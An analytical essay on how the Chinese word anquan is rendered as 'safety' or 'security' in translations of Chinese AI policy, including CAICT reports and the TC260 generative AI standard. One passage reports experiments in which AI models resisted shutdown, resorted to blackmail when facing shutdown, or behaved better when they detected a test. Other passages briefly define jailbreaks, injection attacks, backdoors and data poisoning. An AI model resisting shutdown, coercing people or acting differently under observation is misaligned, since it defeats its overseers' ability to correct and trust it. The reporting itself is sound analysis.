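# The Chinese word anquan and the translation of AI safety and security policy

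## What anquan means and what English separates

Anquan (安全) is the ordinary Chinese word for freedom from danger. It covers both "safety" and "security" in English, so a translator has to pick one or print both. On most subjects translators can follow custom, but there is no settled custom for artificial intelligence. The choice matters there because "AI safety" and "AI security" now name different fields, with their own specialists and methods. Chinese ministries, standards committees, Party bodies and companies have all published documents about AI anquan (人工智能安全) in recent years, and many foreign readers read them only in English.

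The phrase "AI safety" has a particular history in English. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, trace it to worries, prominent from the mid-2000s, about keeping a future superhuman AI beneficial and under control. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, similarly uses it for the risk that very powerful systems do catastrophic harm. He warns that anquan blurs this risk with other concerns, from the cybersecurity of AI models to the policing of politically sensitive content. Someone who sees "AI safety" on a Chinese document may therefore expect rules about catastrophic risks and find rules about hacking or censorship. A reader may also assume that an "AI security" document is only about hacking and miss its pages on loss of human control.

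### Compounds that settle the meaning

Chinese speakers mostly specify the meaning of anquan with the noun beside it. For example, people who see traffic anquan (交通安全) on a road sign understand it as safety rather than security. The Chinese government's 2025 white paper on national security, *China's National Security in the New Era*, is a useful sample of such compounds because it gives the official English beside the Chinese.

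| Chinese | Word for word | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 食品药品安全 | food and drug anquan | food and drug safety |
| 粮食安全 | grain anquan | food security |
| 安全生产 | anquan production | workplace safety |
| 网络安全 | network anquan | cybersecurity |
| 数据安全 | data anquan | data security |
| 国家安全 | national anquan | national security |
| 生物安全 | biological anquan | biosafety and biosecurity |
| 核安全 | nuclear anquan | nuclear safety and security |

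English speakers say "food safety" when they worry that a meal will poison someone and "food security" when they worry that there won't be enough to eat. Chinese speakers use anquan for both and make the distinction by changing the first noun from food to grain. For nuclear power and biology, the translators printed both "safety" and "security" because specialists in those fields distinguish accidents from theft and sabotage.

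Engineering and law have their own fixed compounds containing anquan. The bilingual paper *此安全非彼安全* (*Not All anquan Is the Same*; Zhao, 2026) lists many of them. "Functional anquan" (功能安全) always means functional safety, the discipline of keeping machines from hurting people when their electronics fail. The Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law have fixed two more. Usage still varies somewhat, and three Chinese standards for vehicles have "information anquan" in their Chinese titles but "cybersecurity" in their English ones. This causes little confusion because both terms concern protection against attackers.

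AI anquan has no settled English equivalent. One heading in the white paper lists networks, data and AI and uses anquan once for all three, which the official English translates as "cybersecurity, data security, and AI safety and security". The translators were also inconsistent with less specialised phrases, translating 安全发展 as "secure development" in a passage on the economy and "safe development" in a later one on new technologies. Zhao's most telling example comes from research on how break-ins undermine the safety of machines. English-speaking engineers call this "security-informed safety", which translates literally into Chinese as "anquan-informed anquan".

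Zhao, who wants engineers to adopt a separate Chinese word for security, maintains that his colleagues know the difference between safety and security but have to work out from context which is meant each time. When Chinese specialists write in English, they often make the distinction explicit. The publisher's description of Fang's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety* (2025) lists the use of AI for security, AI security and AI safety as separate topics. A chapter of that book, *AI Security* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses "AI security" only for vulnerabilities inside the system, in its data, framework, algorithm, model or operation. *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines* (Wu, Wang and Shi, 2026) instead uses "security and safety" as a joint term with its own abbreviation.

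### How engineers draw the line

ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for people who write safety standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A safe car can still carry some risk, as long as people can accept it. The definition does not require an attacker. Safety engineers look for failing parts, design flaws, bad weather, and confused operators, and ask how each could lead to harm.

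The usual reference for security is ISO/IEC 27000, which defines only information security: the preservation of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the information. Integrity means that it stays accurate and complete, without tampering. Availability means that authorised users can access it when they need it. A security engineer starts with something worth protecting and asks who might want to steal it, corrupt it or block access to it, and how.

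Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent, and illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob computes it again, and if the numbers don't match, he knows something went wrong. A checksum doesn't protect against an adversary, who can rewrite the message and recompute the checksum, so Alice then needs a code that depends on a secret key. The damage to the message might be identical in both cases, but the defences differ because an adversary, unlike noise, can adapt to a checksum.

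Zhao prefers to distinguish safety from security by the direction of harm, a test he credits to the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. He adds that this is not a complete definition, and one of his examples, a self-driving car, shows how the two kinds of harm can be connected.

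The car's maker has written a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is acceptably safe. In it, the maker claims that its engineers have a mitigation for every hazardous scenario they identified. The car also receives software updates over the air and checks each one's digital signature to make sure it is genuine. Suppose an attacker gets round this check and installs an update that raises how certain the car's perception software must be before it treats a shape as a pedestrian. The car now drives on toward people it would previously have braked for, and it hits someone. No part has failed and the software is running as installed, but harm has passed from the environment to the system and then back to the environment.

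A good reviewer would ask here for both an analysis of hazards on the road and a model of who might tamper with the updates and how. Zhao worries that when the paperwork calls everything an "anquan problem", reviewers may ask for the hazard analysis and forget the tampering model. His example is hypothetical, and he cites no review in which this happened. It still gives a workable rule for reading policy, which is that a clause requiring signature checks is about attacks, even if the harm it prevents is a crash.

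### Misuse, and a new name for a British institute

The tests of direction and intent agree on most cases, but they give different results when someone asks a working chatbot for help in making a chemical weapon and the chatbot provides it. Confidentiality, integrity and availability are all intact, because nobody has broken in or stolen or altered anything. The test of direction makes this a safety failure, since the system has helped to harm the world outside it. The test of intent seems to make it a security matter, since a person set out to do harm.

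English has separate words for safety and security, but English-language writers also disagree about how to use them. Lin and colleagues put misuse at the intersection of the two fields. They note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counts malicious use under safety and keeps "security" for technical interference such as cyberattacks and leaks. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) also makes safety the broader category, covering unacceptable outcomes "whether accidental or adversarial". *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) supports this arrangement because a threat is one type of hazard, so a safety analysis can often include the analysis of threats. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), by contrast, argues that AI companies' safety frameworks, and the laws built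 on them, use "safety" for what is really security, because they enforce boundaries that the developer has drawn and don't show that the whole deployed system carries an acceptable risk.

Yet the British government renamed an institution over this difference. It announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the first AI Safety Summit, to evaluate risks from the most advanced models. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ties the new name to AI's use in developing chemical and biological weapons, in cyber-attacks, and in crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government thus classed these forms of misuse under security, though the *International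 AI Safety Report* had classed them under safety in the same year. The government also gave the institute a criminal misuse team, to work with the Home Office, and ruled out bias and freedom of speech as areas of focus.

It is harder to tell whether the work itself changed. Kyle promised in the release that it "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle's written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), still included risks that come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. The "security" in the institute's name therefore still covers accidents, which the engineers' definition would leave out. Critics did see a shift. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute interprets the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science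 laboratory as a sign that the government is turning toward using AI in defence and national security. The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, gives its mission as a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", which would fit either name.

The minister evidently expected listeners to hear a difference between "safety" and "security", whether or not the work in the laboratories changed. A translator who uses anquan for both can't convey that difference, because the institute then has the same Chinese name before and after the renaming.

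### The sense that neither English word signals

Chinese officials also use anquan for the protection of Communist Party rule. Xi Jinping presented the doctrine behind this usage (总体国家安全观) on 15 April 2014. Official translators call it a "holistic approach to national security", and many analysts call it "comprehensive national security". The 2025 white paper lists twenty domains that the doctrine covers, starting with politics and including the military, finance, food, the deep sea, data and artificial intelligence.

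The core of political security (政治安全) in this doctrine is the security of state power and of the political system, which for China means keeping the Party in government and maintaining the socialist system. The white paper calls political security the "lifeline" of national security and ranks it above the other domains. Officials are to plan security in every other domain with political security in view, and to stop non-political risks from turning into political ones. The official English translation softens this a little by using "political stability" where the Chinese repeats "political security". The same chapter counts the security of ideology and a "healthy and clean cyberspace" as part of protecting political security.

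An English reader might accept "national security" as a name for some of this, but hardly anyone would guess that "AI security", let alone "AI safety", can refer in Chinese regulation to what a chatbot may write about the Party. Sheehan describes China's first rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, issued in the early 2020s. Companies had to carry out anquan evaluations of their algorithms to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed citizens' economic and social rights. He translates these as "safety/security" evaluations, with a slash, as some analysts do when they judge anquan ambiguous.

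The doctrine makes political control a possible meaning of AI anquan, but only the text of a given document can show whether it is the actual one. Other uses of the word need not be political either. The white paper denies that it stretches security over everything, and although a reader may doubt this of a list with twenty entries, most of the entries have ordinary content. Nuclear anquan, for example, involves reactors. The white paper's short passage on AI reports a system of regulation and assessment for "AI safety and security" without specifying which dangers it covers.

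Anquan can refer to four different concerns. Attacks are deliberate actions against an AI system, its data or its users, such as the tampered update. Accidents are harms from a system that fails or behaves in ways nobody intended, including loss of human control. Misuse is the deliberate use of a working system to harm others. Political control means rules that keep an AI system's output within limits set by the Party. A single document may address several of these concerns, and the English word on its cover is weak evidence of which, so readers need to check the text itself.

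## Two CAICT reports, translated as "security" and as "safety/security"

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a government think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that advises but does not make law. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, credits it with a central role in setting AI standards, testing models and gathering safety commitments from companies. Two CAICT reports with AI anquan in their Chinese titles appeared in English about seven years apart, the first as a paper on "security" and the second as a report on "safety/security".

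### The 2018 white paper

CAICT published the first report, 人工智能安全白皮书, in September 2018. DigiChina, then a translation project at the American think tank New America, published excerpts in English in February 2019 and called the report the "Artificial Intelligence Security White Paper". In DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), the section that defines AI anquan starts with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov and his three laws of robotics from 1942. It then moves to Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the 23 Asilomar Principles of 2017, a list of commitments for keeping advanced AI beneficial. An English-speaking writer might well open a paper on AI safety this way, but probably not a paper on hacking. Yet DigiChina translated the question that runs from Asimov to Musk as how to make AI "more secure and ethical".

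CAICT's project team divides AI anquan into three parts: reducing the dangers that come from immature technology and malicious use, using AI more widely in cybersecurity and public safety, and building a management system that keeps AI's development safe and steady. The second part makes the term much broader than either English phrase, because it includes AI as a means of protection as well as a source of danger. The team's list of six applications includes network protection, financial risk control, "information censorship" and the monitoring of public opinion, so using AI to find forbidden posts counts as AI anquan work under this definition.

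The word "censorship" is a translator's choice. The same team repeated its list of applications in CAICT's 2019 white paper on AI data security, where the Chinese term is 信息审查. 审查 can mean neutral review or censorship. DigiChina's translation is blunter but fair, since the task described is the rapid review of "various forms of expression" and of harmful online content.

The team sorts the dangers into six categories, which cut across the four concerns of attacks, accidents, misuse and political control.

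| CAICT's category, in DigiChina's English | What it contains | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Weak points in networks and machine-learning frameworks, backdoors, malicious use of AI | Attacks, misuse |
| Data security | Biased training data, tampering, leaks of private data | Accidents, attacks |
| Algorithmic security | Flawed designs and decisions, models that nobody can explain | Accidents |
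| Information security | AI in the spread of information, the content of smart products | Misuse, political control |
| Societal security | Unemployment, damage to ethics, physical injury | Accidents, though unemployment fits none of the four |
| National security | Military uses of AI, its effect on public opinion, threats to the political system | Misuse, political control |

"Information security" can mislead English readers here. They would expect the ISO definition, which covers confidentiality, integrity and availability, but CAICT's category is mostly about the content of the information. "Algorithmic security" is also an odd phrase, because "security" suggests protection from attack, and an opaque or badly designed model can be dangerous even if nobody attacks it.

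The clearest case for translating anquan as "safety" comes near the end of the excerpts. The team notes that self-driving cars and intelligent robots are still immature and "may lead to security incidents". Most English speakers would call a crash caused by a self-driving car a safety incident, or just an accident. The proposed remedy, which has more to do with political control, is for officials to guide public opinion about such incidents and "reduce social anxiety" so that the industry has room to develop. An English reader would look for these two concerns in different documents.

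DigiChina did use "safety" where the context seemed to require it. Its translators wrote "safety supervision pilots" for automatic driving and service robots, and used both "public safety" and "public security". But the phrase "AI safety" never appears in the excerpts, so someone searching for Chinese views on "AI safety" could easily miss them.

That person would not have missed much about loss of control. It is not one of the six categories, and the team even hopes that international research will move AI "from specialized intelligence toward general intelligence". The recommendations on ethics are closer to what such a reader would want: that AI be more consistent with human values, that countries avoid an AI arms race, and that the whole of society share in the prosperity AI creates. All three are similar to items on the Asilomar list.

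### What early readers made of it

Nobody seems to have documented a misreading of the white paper, and the surviving reactions from February 2019 suggest that readers did not misread it. Gregory Allen cited it in a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019) two weeks before DigiChina published its excerpts. He too called it a "Security White Paper", and he highlighted its appeal to avoid an arms race. New America's *DigiChina Digest* (2019) introduced the translation as a framework for "security and safety risks", which partly corrects the title.

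DigiChina also invited specialists to comment. Triolo and Stix, in *Online Symposium*, described the subject as "AI and security/safety", already using the slash but with the words in the opposite order from "safety/security". Elsa Kania, a specialist in Chinese military technology, found much that was familiar from "recent debates on AI safety", such as defective algorithms. She also warned that the paper's concern for the political system gave it an ideological side, and that Chinese officials interpret "harmful" content broadly. Rui Zhong of the Wilson Center thought the political side mattered most, and expected regulators to restrain anything in AI that might disrupt the work of the government and the Party. Justin Sherman, a cybersecurity fellow at New America, was more hopeful. He wrote that it was wrong to say China had no regard for AI ethics, and that the two countries might share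 an interest in safe AI.

These commentators disagreed about what was important in the paper, but none of them thought it was only about hacking. Their reactions are limited evidence of how others understood it, because DigiChina had asked them to read it and most already worked on China or cybersecurity. People who saw the word "security" and moved on would have left no comment. The white paper may have misled such readers, but this has not been documented.

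### The 2025 report

The second report is 人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）, which CAICT released in January 2026. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translated the first half of a slide version for his newsletter, ChinAI. The newsletter's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* lists the four authors' affiliations as CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

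Much of what Ding highlights is security in the engineers' sense. The slides cite JailbreakRadar, a German cybersecurity centre's study of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. They also cite a list of ten critical vulnerabilities in large language models from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which catalogues software weaknesses. The example of misuse is KawaiiGPT, a black-market tool that people could find on the code-sharing site GitHub and set up in under five minutes.

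Other slides are about safety. One lists "value alignment lapses" (价值对齐失效), in which a model's behaviour departs from the values its developers intended, among the unknown risks of fast-improving models. Another reports a test of hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods as fact, in which all fifteen models had rates above 10 percent. CAICT's full report gives rates above 10 percent for language models and above 30 percent for multimodal models, which also handle material such as images.

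The full text says more about loss of control than the slides that Ding singled out, and the material is what a Western reader would expect in a report on AI safety. It describes an experiment by Palisade Research, an American group, in which OpenAI's model o3 resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 runs. It also describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing shutdown, resorted to blackmail 84 percent of the time, and research on models that behave better when they detect a test. In the closing pages, CAICT says it is very uncertain whether AI that surpasses human intelligence would act in line with humanity's core interests.

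Political control is less visible in the 2025 report than in the 2018 paper, which listed threats to the political system among its national security risks. The newer report has no such entry, but it describes China's algorithm filings, anquan assessments and campaigns against the abuse of AI, and it recommends filters with regularly updated lists of sensitive words. CAICT also has a set of tests that begins with "bottom lines and red lines" for content. The slash in Ding's title is at least a hint that the subject is wider than safety.

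CAICT divides AI risks into "endogenous anquan" (内生安全), which concerns the model itself, and "derivative anquan" (衍生安全), which concerns the effects of its use. The first category includes hallucination, resistance to shutdown and jailbreaks. The second includes hijacked software agents, biased hiring tools and users who grow emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Both categories mix safety and security problems, so a translator could not simply use "safety" for one and "security" for the other.

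Elsewhere the Chinese text does separate the two ideas. It says that large models bring more than "traditional anquan vulnerabilities" (传统安全漏洞), and gives failed value alignment and loss of control as examples of what is new. Here "traditional" conveys roughly what "security" would in English. When the text discusses the British institute that replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, it has to print both names in English. It explains the change as a turn from large-scale risks to practical applications, whereas the British government emphasised crime and national security.

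### Why the English changed

Changes in content can't be the main reason for the new title, because the 2018 paper already covered both accidents and attacks, and "safety/security" would have suited it just as well. The content did change, though. In 2018 CAICT worried about accidents caused by biased data, opaque algorithms and immature machines, and by 2025 it could cite experiments in which models deceived their testers.

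A shift in English usage is a more plausible explanation. In 2019, at least some writers used "AI security" in a broad sense. Jessica Cussins Newman of Berkeley, another of DigiChina's commentators, had just published a paper called *Toward AI Security*, and she welcomed CAICT's framework because it went beyond national security and cybersecurity. From 2023 governments set up AI safety institutes, and the phrase "AI safety" became much more prominent. CAICT used it too in April 2024, when it launched a set of tests under the English name "AI Safety Benchmark". After that, a translation that used only "security" would probably have suggested a narrower report than the same word did to DigiChina's readers in 2019.

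But the choice of word doesn't change neatly with the date. Ding (2018), in *Translation*, had already used the heading "Safety, Ethics, and Privacy Issues" for part of another Chinese white paper. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translates Chinese policy documents, used "security" in the title of its *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper 2019 Edition* (2019) but "security and safety standards" in the summary. CSET's summary of a later CAICT paper, *Artificial Intelligence White Paper (2022)* (2022), refers to "trustworthiness and safety". "Security" was still in use in 2026. taibo.cn's *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology releases Research Report* (2026), an English notice that reads like machine translation, describes the 2025 report as being on "Security Governance" and then switches between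 "security" and "safety" in the text.

The best evidence that the wording depends on the translator comes from a third CAICT report, on AI anquan research, from November 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* translates its title as "AI Safety/Security Research Report", while AI Safety in China calls it an "AI safety report". They give different page counts but almost certainly describe the same document, since both date it to November and report identical results for fifteen coding models, two of them rated high-risk. The source text and the target language are the same, so the difference must come from the translators. Concordia's choice of "safety" suits a newsletter about AI safety, although the newsletter also reports that CAICT gave loss of control only medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger very severe but unlikely in the near term. Ding does not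 use the slash consistently. He wrote "AI Safety" in his headline, "safety/security" for the report's title and "content security risk" for a finding that 6 percent of a DeepSeek model's reasoning touched on sensitive categories.

In the same issue, Ding corrected his earlier conclusion that CAICT's benchmark was narrowing toward hallucination tests. He attributed the mistake to overlooking its detailed assessments of coding models, not to the word anquan.

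## The national standard for generative AI services

TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes the tests that companies apply to a chatbot before they register it with regulators, whereas CAICT can only advise. TC260's main document on the subject is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. In Chinese it sets out 安全基本要求, or "basic anquan requirements". Its official English title uses "security" for anquan: *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025). CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), uses "Basic Safety Requirements" instead.

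In a translator's note, CSET quotes the drafters' English title and explains that it prefers "safety" in most places because the drafters are "mainly discussing the prevention of accidents or unforeseen problems" rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage. Readers can check this claim against the text of the standard.

### From draft to national standard

TC260 published a first draft of the standard on 11 October 2023, three months after the CAC and six other government bodies issued their Interim Measures for generative AI services. The draft set out how companies should comply with the measures. CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), already lists the 31 risks that companies must test for, but its chapters on training data, models and services contain nothing about attacks. Some of the draft's requirements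 were stricter than the later ones; for example, answers could not contain any errors.

The committee finished the text on 29 February 2024 as a technical document, TC260-003. It already had two English titles: TC260's own, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), and that of CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). On errors, companies now only had to take technical measures to reduce them. They also had to watch for malicious inputs, audit their code for vulnerabilities, and assess whether their supply of chips and software was secure.

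One passage in TC260-003 covers what English-speaking readers would recognise as AI safety. It tells companies to watch for long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also asks them to pay attention to the use of AI in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. CSET's translators called the malware and weapons dangers "security risks", although they had used "safety" in the title. The British government also classed these kinds of misuse under security a year later.

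TC260 dropped this passage from the national standard. Neither the main chapters of the draft it released on 17 May 2024 nor the final standard mentions deception, self-replication or weapons. The committee covers loss of control in a separate framework, for which it chose the English word "safety". In this respect, "safety" suited the 2024 document better than the standard that replaced it.

The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration issued the final standard on 25 April 2025, and TC260 put the text online two months later. The drafting organisations include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud, the national computer emergency response team and a research institute of the police ministry. They dropped the clause on supply chains and added regular checks for backdoors, rules for models that run on a user's own device, and a long appendix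 on assessment methods. The "T" in GB/T means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but the drafters wrote it to support registration, so companies have a strong reason to follow it. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and release new models so fast.

### The 31 risks

Appendix A of the standard lists 31 risks in training data and in what a model generates, in five groups.

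Eight of them are types of content that violate the "socialist core values", the Party's official list of values. Three are plainly about protecting the state and Party rule: inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, endangering national security or harming the country's image, and inciting separatism or undermining national unity and social stability. Another three are promoting terrorism or extremism, promoting ethnic hatred, and promoting violence or pornography, much of which content moderators in many other countries would also remove. The last two, "false and harmful information" and anything else that the law prohibits, are broad enough that officials could apply them to politics or to ordinary fraud.

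Nine risks concern discrimination. Eight cover ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation and health, and the ninth covers other kinds. English-speaking developers usually discuss these as bias or fairness. Some count them under AI safety, but few would call them security issues, and the British institute excluded bias from its work when it put "security" in its name.

Five are commercial: infringing intellectual property, breaching business ethics, disclosing trade secrets, using algorithms or data to compete unfairly, and other commercial violations. Seven more concern other people's physical and mental health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information, and other rights.

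The last two risks are inaccuracy and unreliability, and they apply only to services that need a higher level of anquan, such as those providing medical information, psychological counselling, financial information or industrial control. An inaccurate answer seriously contradicts scientific common sense or "mainstream" understanding. An unreliable one contains no serious error but doesn't help the user. These risks are the closest to what a safety engineer would look for, since a wrong answer from a medical chatbot can injure someone.

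None of the 31 risks in the appendix is an attack on the AI system. Theft could lead to the disclosure of trade secrets or personal information, but the appendix covers only the content of the data and the answers, regardless of how it got there. The list also omits loss of human control.

### How companies test for them

The tests show that the drafters care most about the risks on socialist core values, followed by those on discrimination. A company needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords for finding risky content, including at least 200 for each of the eight risks on socialist core values and at least 100 for each of the nine on discrimination. The quotas for these two groups add up to 2,500 keywords, of which 1,600 are for socialist core values. The other three groups of risks have no quota.

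Companies are to update the keyword library at least once a week, according to the actual needs of "cybersecurity" (网络安全). An English-speaking security engineer would expect weekly updates to a list of viruses, but probably not to a list of words about separatism or pornography. The standard evidently uses even this narrower compound, which has a fixed English translation, for content control.

The company also needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which it updates monthly. The bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks concerning socialist core values and discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14 risks. These minimums total 850 questions for the first group and 280 for the second, and the company can distribute the remaining 870 as it chooses.

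Assessors then draw at least 1,000 questions at random, put them to the model and have people judge the answers. They run a second test of the same size using keywords or classification models, which are programs that sort content into categories. In both tests, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. This threshold applies to the model's raw output, before the company's filters remove anything, so it is less lenient than it sounds.

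A separate test covers refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering the risks related to socialist core values and discrimination, and at least 500 that it should answer. Assessors sample at least 300 questions from each set. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the sampled questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

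The questions a model should answer include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a general chatbot can't pass by refusing everything political. It has to give acceptable answers. A specialised model, such as one for engineers, may leave out subjects it does not deal with, but the company must then add those subjects to the questions the model refuses.

The standard also sets limits for training data. TC260 classes all the risks except inaccuracy and unreliability as "illegal and unhealthy information" (违法不良信息), and companies may not use a source if more than 5 percent of its content is of this kind. After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent of them must be clean. In an automated check of at least 10 percent of the data, at least 98 percent must be clean.

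The 5 percent limit and the 90 percent pass rate are in the main text, while the sizes of the keyword library and question banks are in an appendix marked "for reference". The list of 31 risks, which was a binding part of TC260-003, is now also for reference only. This change probably makes little difference, because the clause with the 90 percent pass rate still depends on the list.

### The clauses on attacks

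The standard also includes some conventional security requirements. Companies must regularly check their models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants and can later trigger. If they find one, they can retrain the model or make it "unlearn" the behaviour. They must monitor user input for attempts to steal data and for injection attacks, in which the input contains unauthorised instructions. They must also audit their code and frameworks for vulnerabilities, and separate the environment where they train a model from the one where it answers users, so that data does not leak between them.

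In these clauses, CSET's translators often switch to "security". They write "security audits", "security vulnerabilities" and "security incidents", and they title the clause on separate environments "Model Environment Security". But they title the clause on backdoors "Model Training Safety". In the appendix on assessment methods, they translate the heading for separate environments as "Model Environment Safety", although the Chinese (模型环境安全) is the same in both places.

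Conversely, the word "security" in this translation does not reliably indicate that a clause is about attacks. Companies must install what CSET calls an "on-device security module" for models that run on a phone or laptop. The module's first task is to check the model's answers against a keyword library, so it is mainly a content filter, though an English reader might take the name to mean something that protects encryption keys. CSET also refers to "keyword libraries and related security configurations".

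### How well CSET's reason fits

The table sorts ten sample clauses by concern. The last two columns give a judgement of what an ordinary English-speaking reader would expect from the title alone.

| Clause in the 2025 standard | Concern | Expected under "security"? | Expected under "safety"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the model for backdoors | Attacks | Yes | Probably not |
| Monitor inputs for injection attacks and data theft | Attacks | Yes | Probably not |
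| Keep training and user-facing environments apart | Attacks | Yes | No |
| Reduce errors in answers | Accidents | No | Yes |
| Back up data and models to keep the service running | Accidents | Yes | Perhaps |
| Refuse questions that plainly try to elicit illegal content | Misuse, political control | Perhaps | Yes |
| Suspend users who keep entering illegal content | Misuse, political control | Perhaps | Perhaps |
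| Keep out calls to overthrow the socialist system | Political control | No | No |
| Let parents limit children's time on the service | None of the four | No | Perhaps |
| Respect intellectual property in training data | None of the four | No | No |

CSET is right that protection against attackers is a small part of the standard, though it was an even smaller part of the October 2023 draft, for which CSET first wrote its note. The translators reprinted the note word for word in April 2024, December 2024 and May 2026 while TC260 was adding clauses on malicious inputs and backdoors, so the note now describes the standard less accurately than it once did.

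The other half of the reason is weaker, because "accidents or unforeseen problems" is a poor description of most of the 31 risks. Assessors judge an answer by its content, so one that calls for the overthrow of the socialist system fails whether the model produced it unprompted or a user tricked the model into it. Some clauses also target deliberate misuse. TC260-003 had companies suspend anyone who entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day. Under the 2025 standard, companies set and publish their own threshold.

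CSET describes the standard differently elsewhere. The summary at the front of CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), its translation of the May 2024 draft, says the standard's main purpose is to prevent content that "the Communist Party finds objectionable". Its examples include pornography, hate speech, copyright infringement and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. The note about accidents appears a few pages later in the same document. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025), an overview of the whole family of standards, repeats the point about objectionable content and does not mention accidents. The summaries are closer to the standard's text than the note, although they attribute some rules to the Party's objections that most governments also have, such as those on copyright and defamation.

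A better argument for "safety" than the one CSET gives is that a company training a chatbot does not want it to produce banned content, so from the company's point of view a banned answer is unintended behaviour. English-speaking developers also use "safety" for training a model to refuse hateful or dangerous requests, and the methods in the standard are much the same as theirs. Companies write questions that provoke bad answers, fine-tune the model on good ones, and measure how often it refuses. If "safety" means making a model behave as its developer is supposed to make it behave, the word fits most of the standard, but readers cannot tell from it that the rules for behaviour include political ones.

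Other English-language writers have mostly kept "security". Concordia AI calls this family of standards "AI security", although its newsletter preferred "safety" for a CAICT report. *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, an article from the law publisher Conventus Law, also uses "security" in its title, but it explains the categories of illegal and undesirable information, so its readers would soon learn that the subject is wider than hacking.

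Digital Policy Alert's database entry *TC260 adopted standard Basic Requirements for Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* classifies the standard as "cybersecurity regulation". Someone who searched such a database only for rules on content might miss it, partly because the standard's title begins with "Cybersecurity technology", as it does in CSET's version. This misreading is possible, but there is no record of anyone making it.

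### The standards on training data and annotation

Two companion standards came out on the same day in April 2025 and took effect with the main one. One covers the data that companies use to train models, and the other covers annotation, which means labelling examples or writing sample answers for a system to learn from. Both Chinese titles contain 安全规范, which the drafters translated as "security specification".

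CSET's 2026 translation of the main standard names its two companions in the same sentence, calling one "Data Annotation Safety Specifications" and the other "Security Specifications" for training data. Six months earlier, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025), a translation of the draft training data standard, had used "safety" for that standard too. A note there says the translators render anquan as "safety", "security" or a combination of both "at the translator's discretion". The translation of the annotation draft, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, has the same note. This explanation is more modest and more accurate than the one about accidents.

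"Security" is a reasonable translation of *anquan* in much of the training data standard. *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025) requires companies to keep backups and protect data in transit, for example by encrypting it. It also describes two kinds of data poisoning. An attacker may add a large amount of wrongly labelled data to make a model worse in general, or a smaller amount with particular features to make the model fail only on certain inputs.

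The standard is stricter about content than about data poisoning. Companies "shall" (应) keep illegal and unhealthy information to 5 percent or less of the data they collect, but they only "should" (宜) check for poisoned data. Assessors treat that check as optional, along with a "value alignment" (价值对齐) check for fine-tuning data that conflicts with human values or ethics. "Value alignment" is a phrase from AI safety research, and few readers would expect it in a "security specification".

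The strangest English term in this family of standards is "security data annotation" (安全性数据标注), from the annotation standard. It refers to annotation that makes a model's answers more 安全, as distinct from annotation that teaches the model to do a task. An English-speaking engineer would probably take it to mean labelling computer viruses or records of break-ins. CSET's translation, "safety data annotation", is much clearer.

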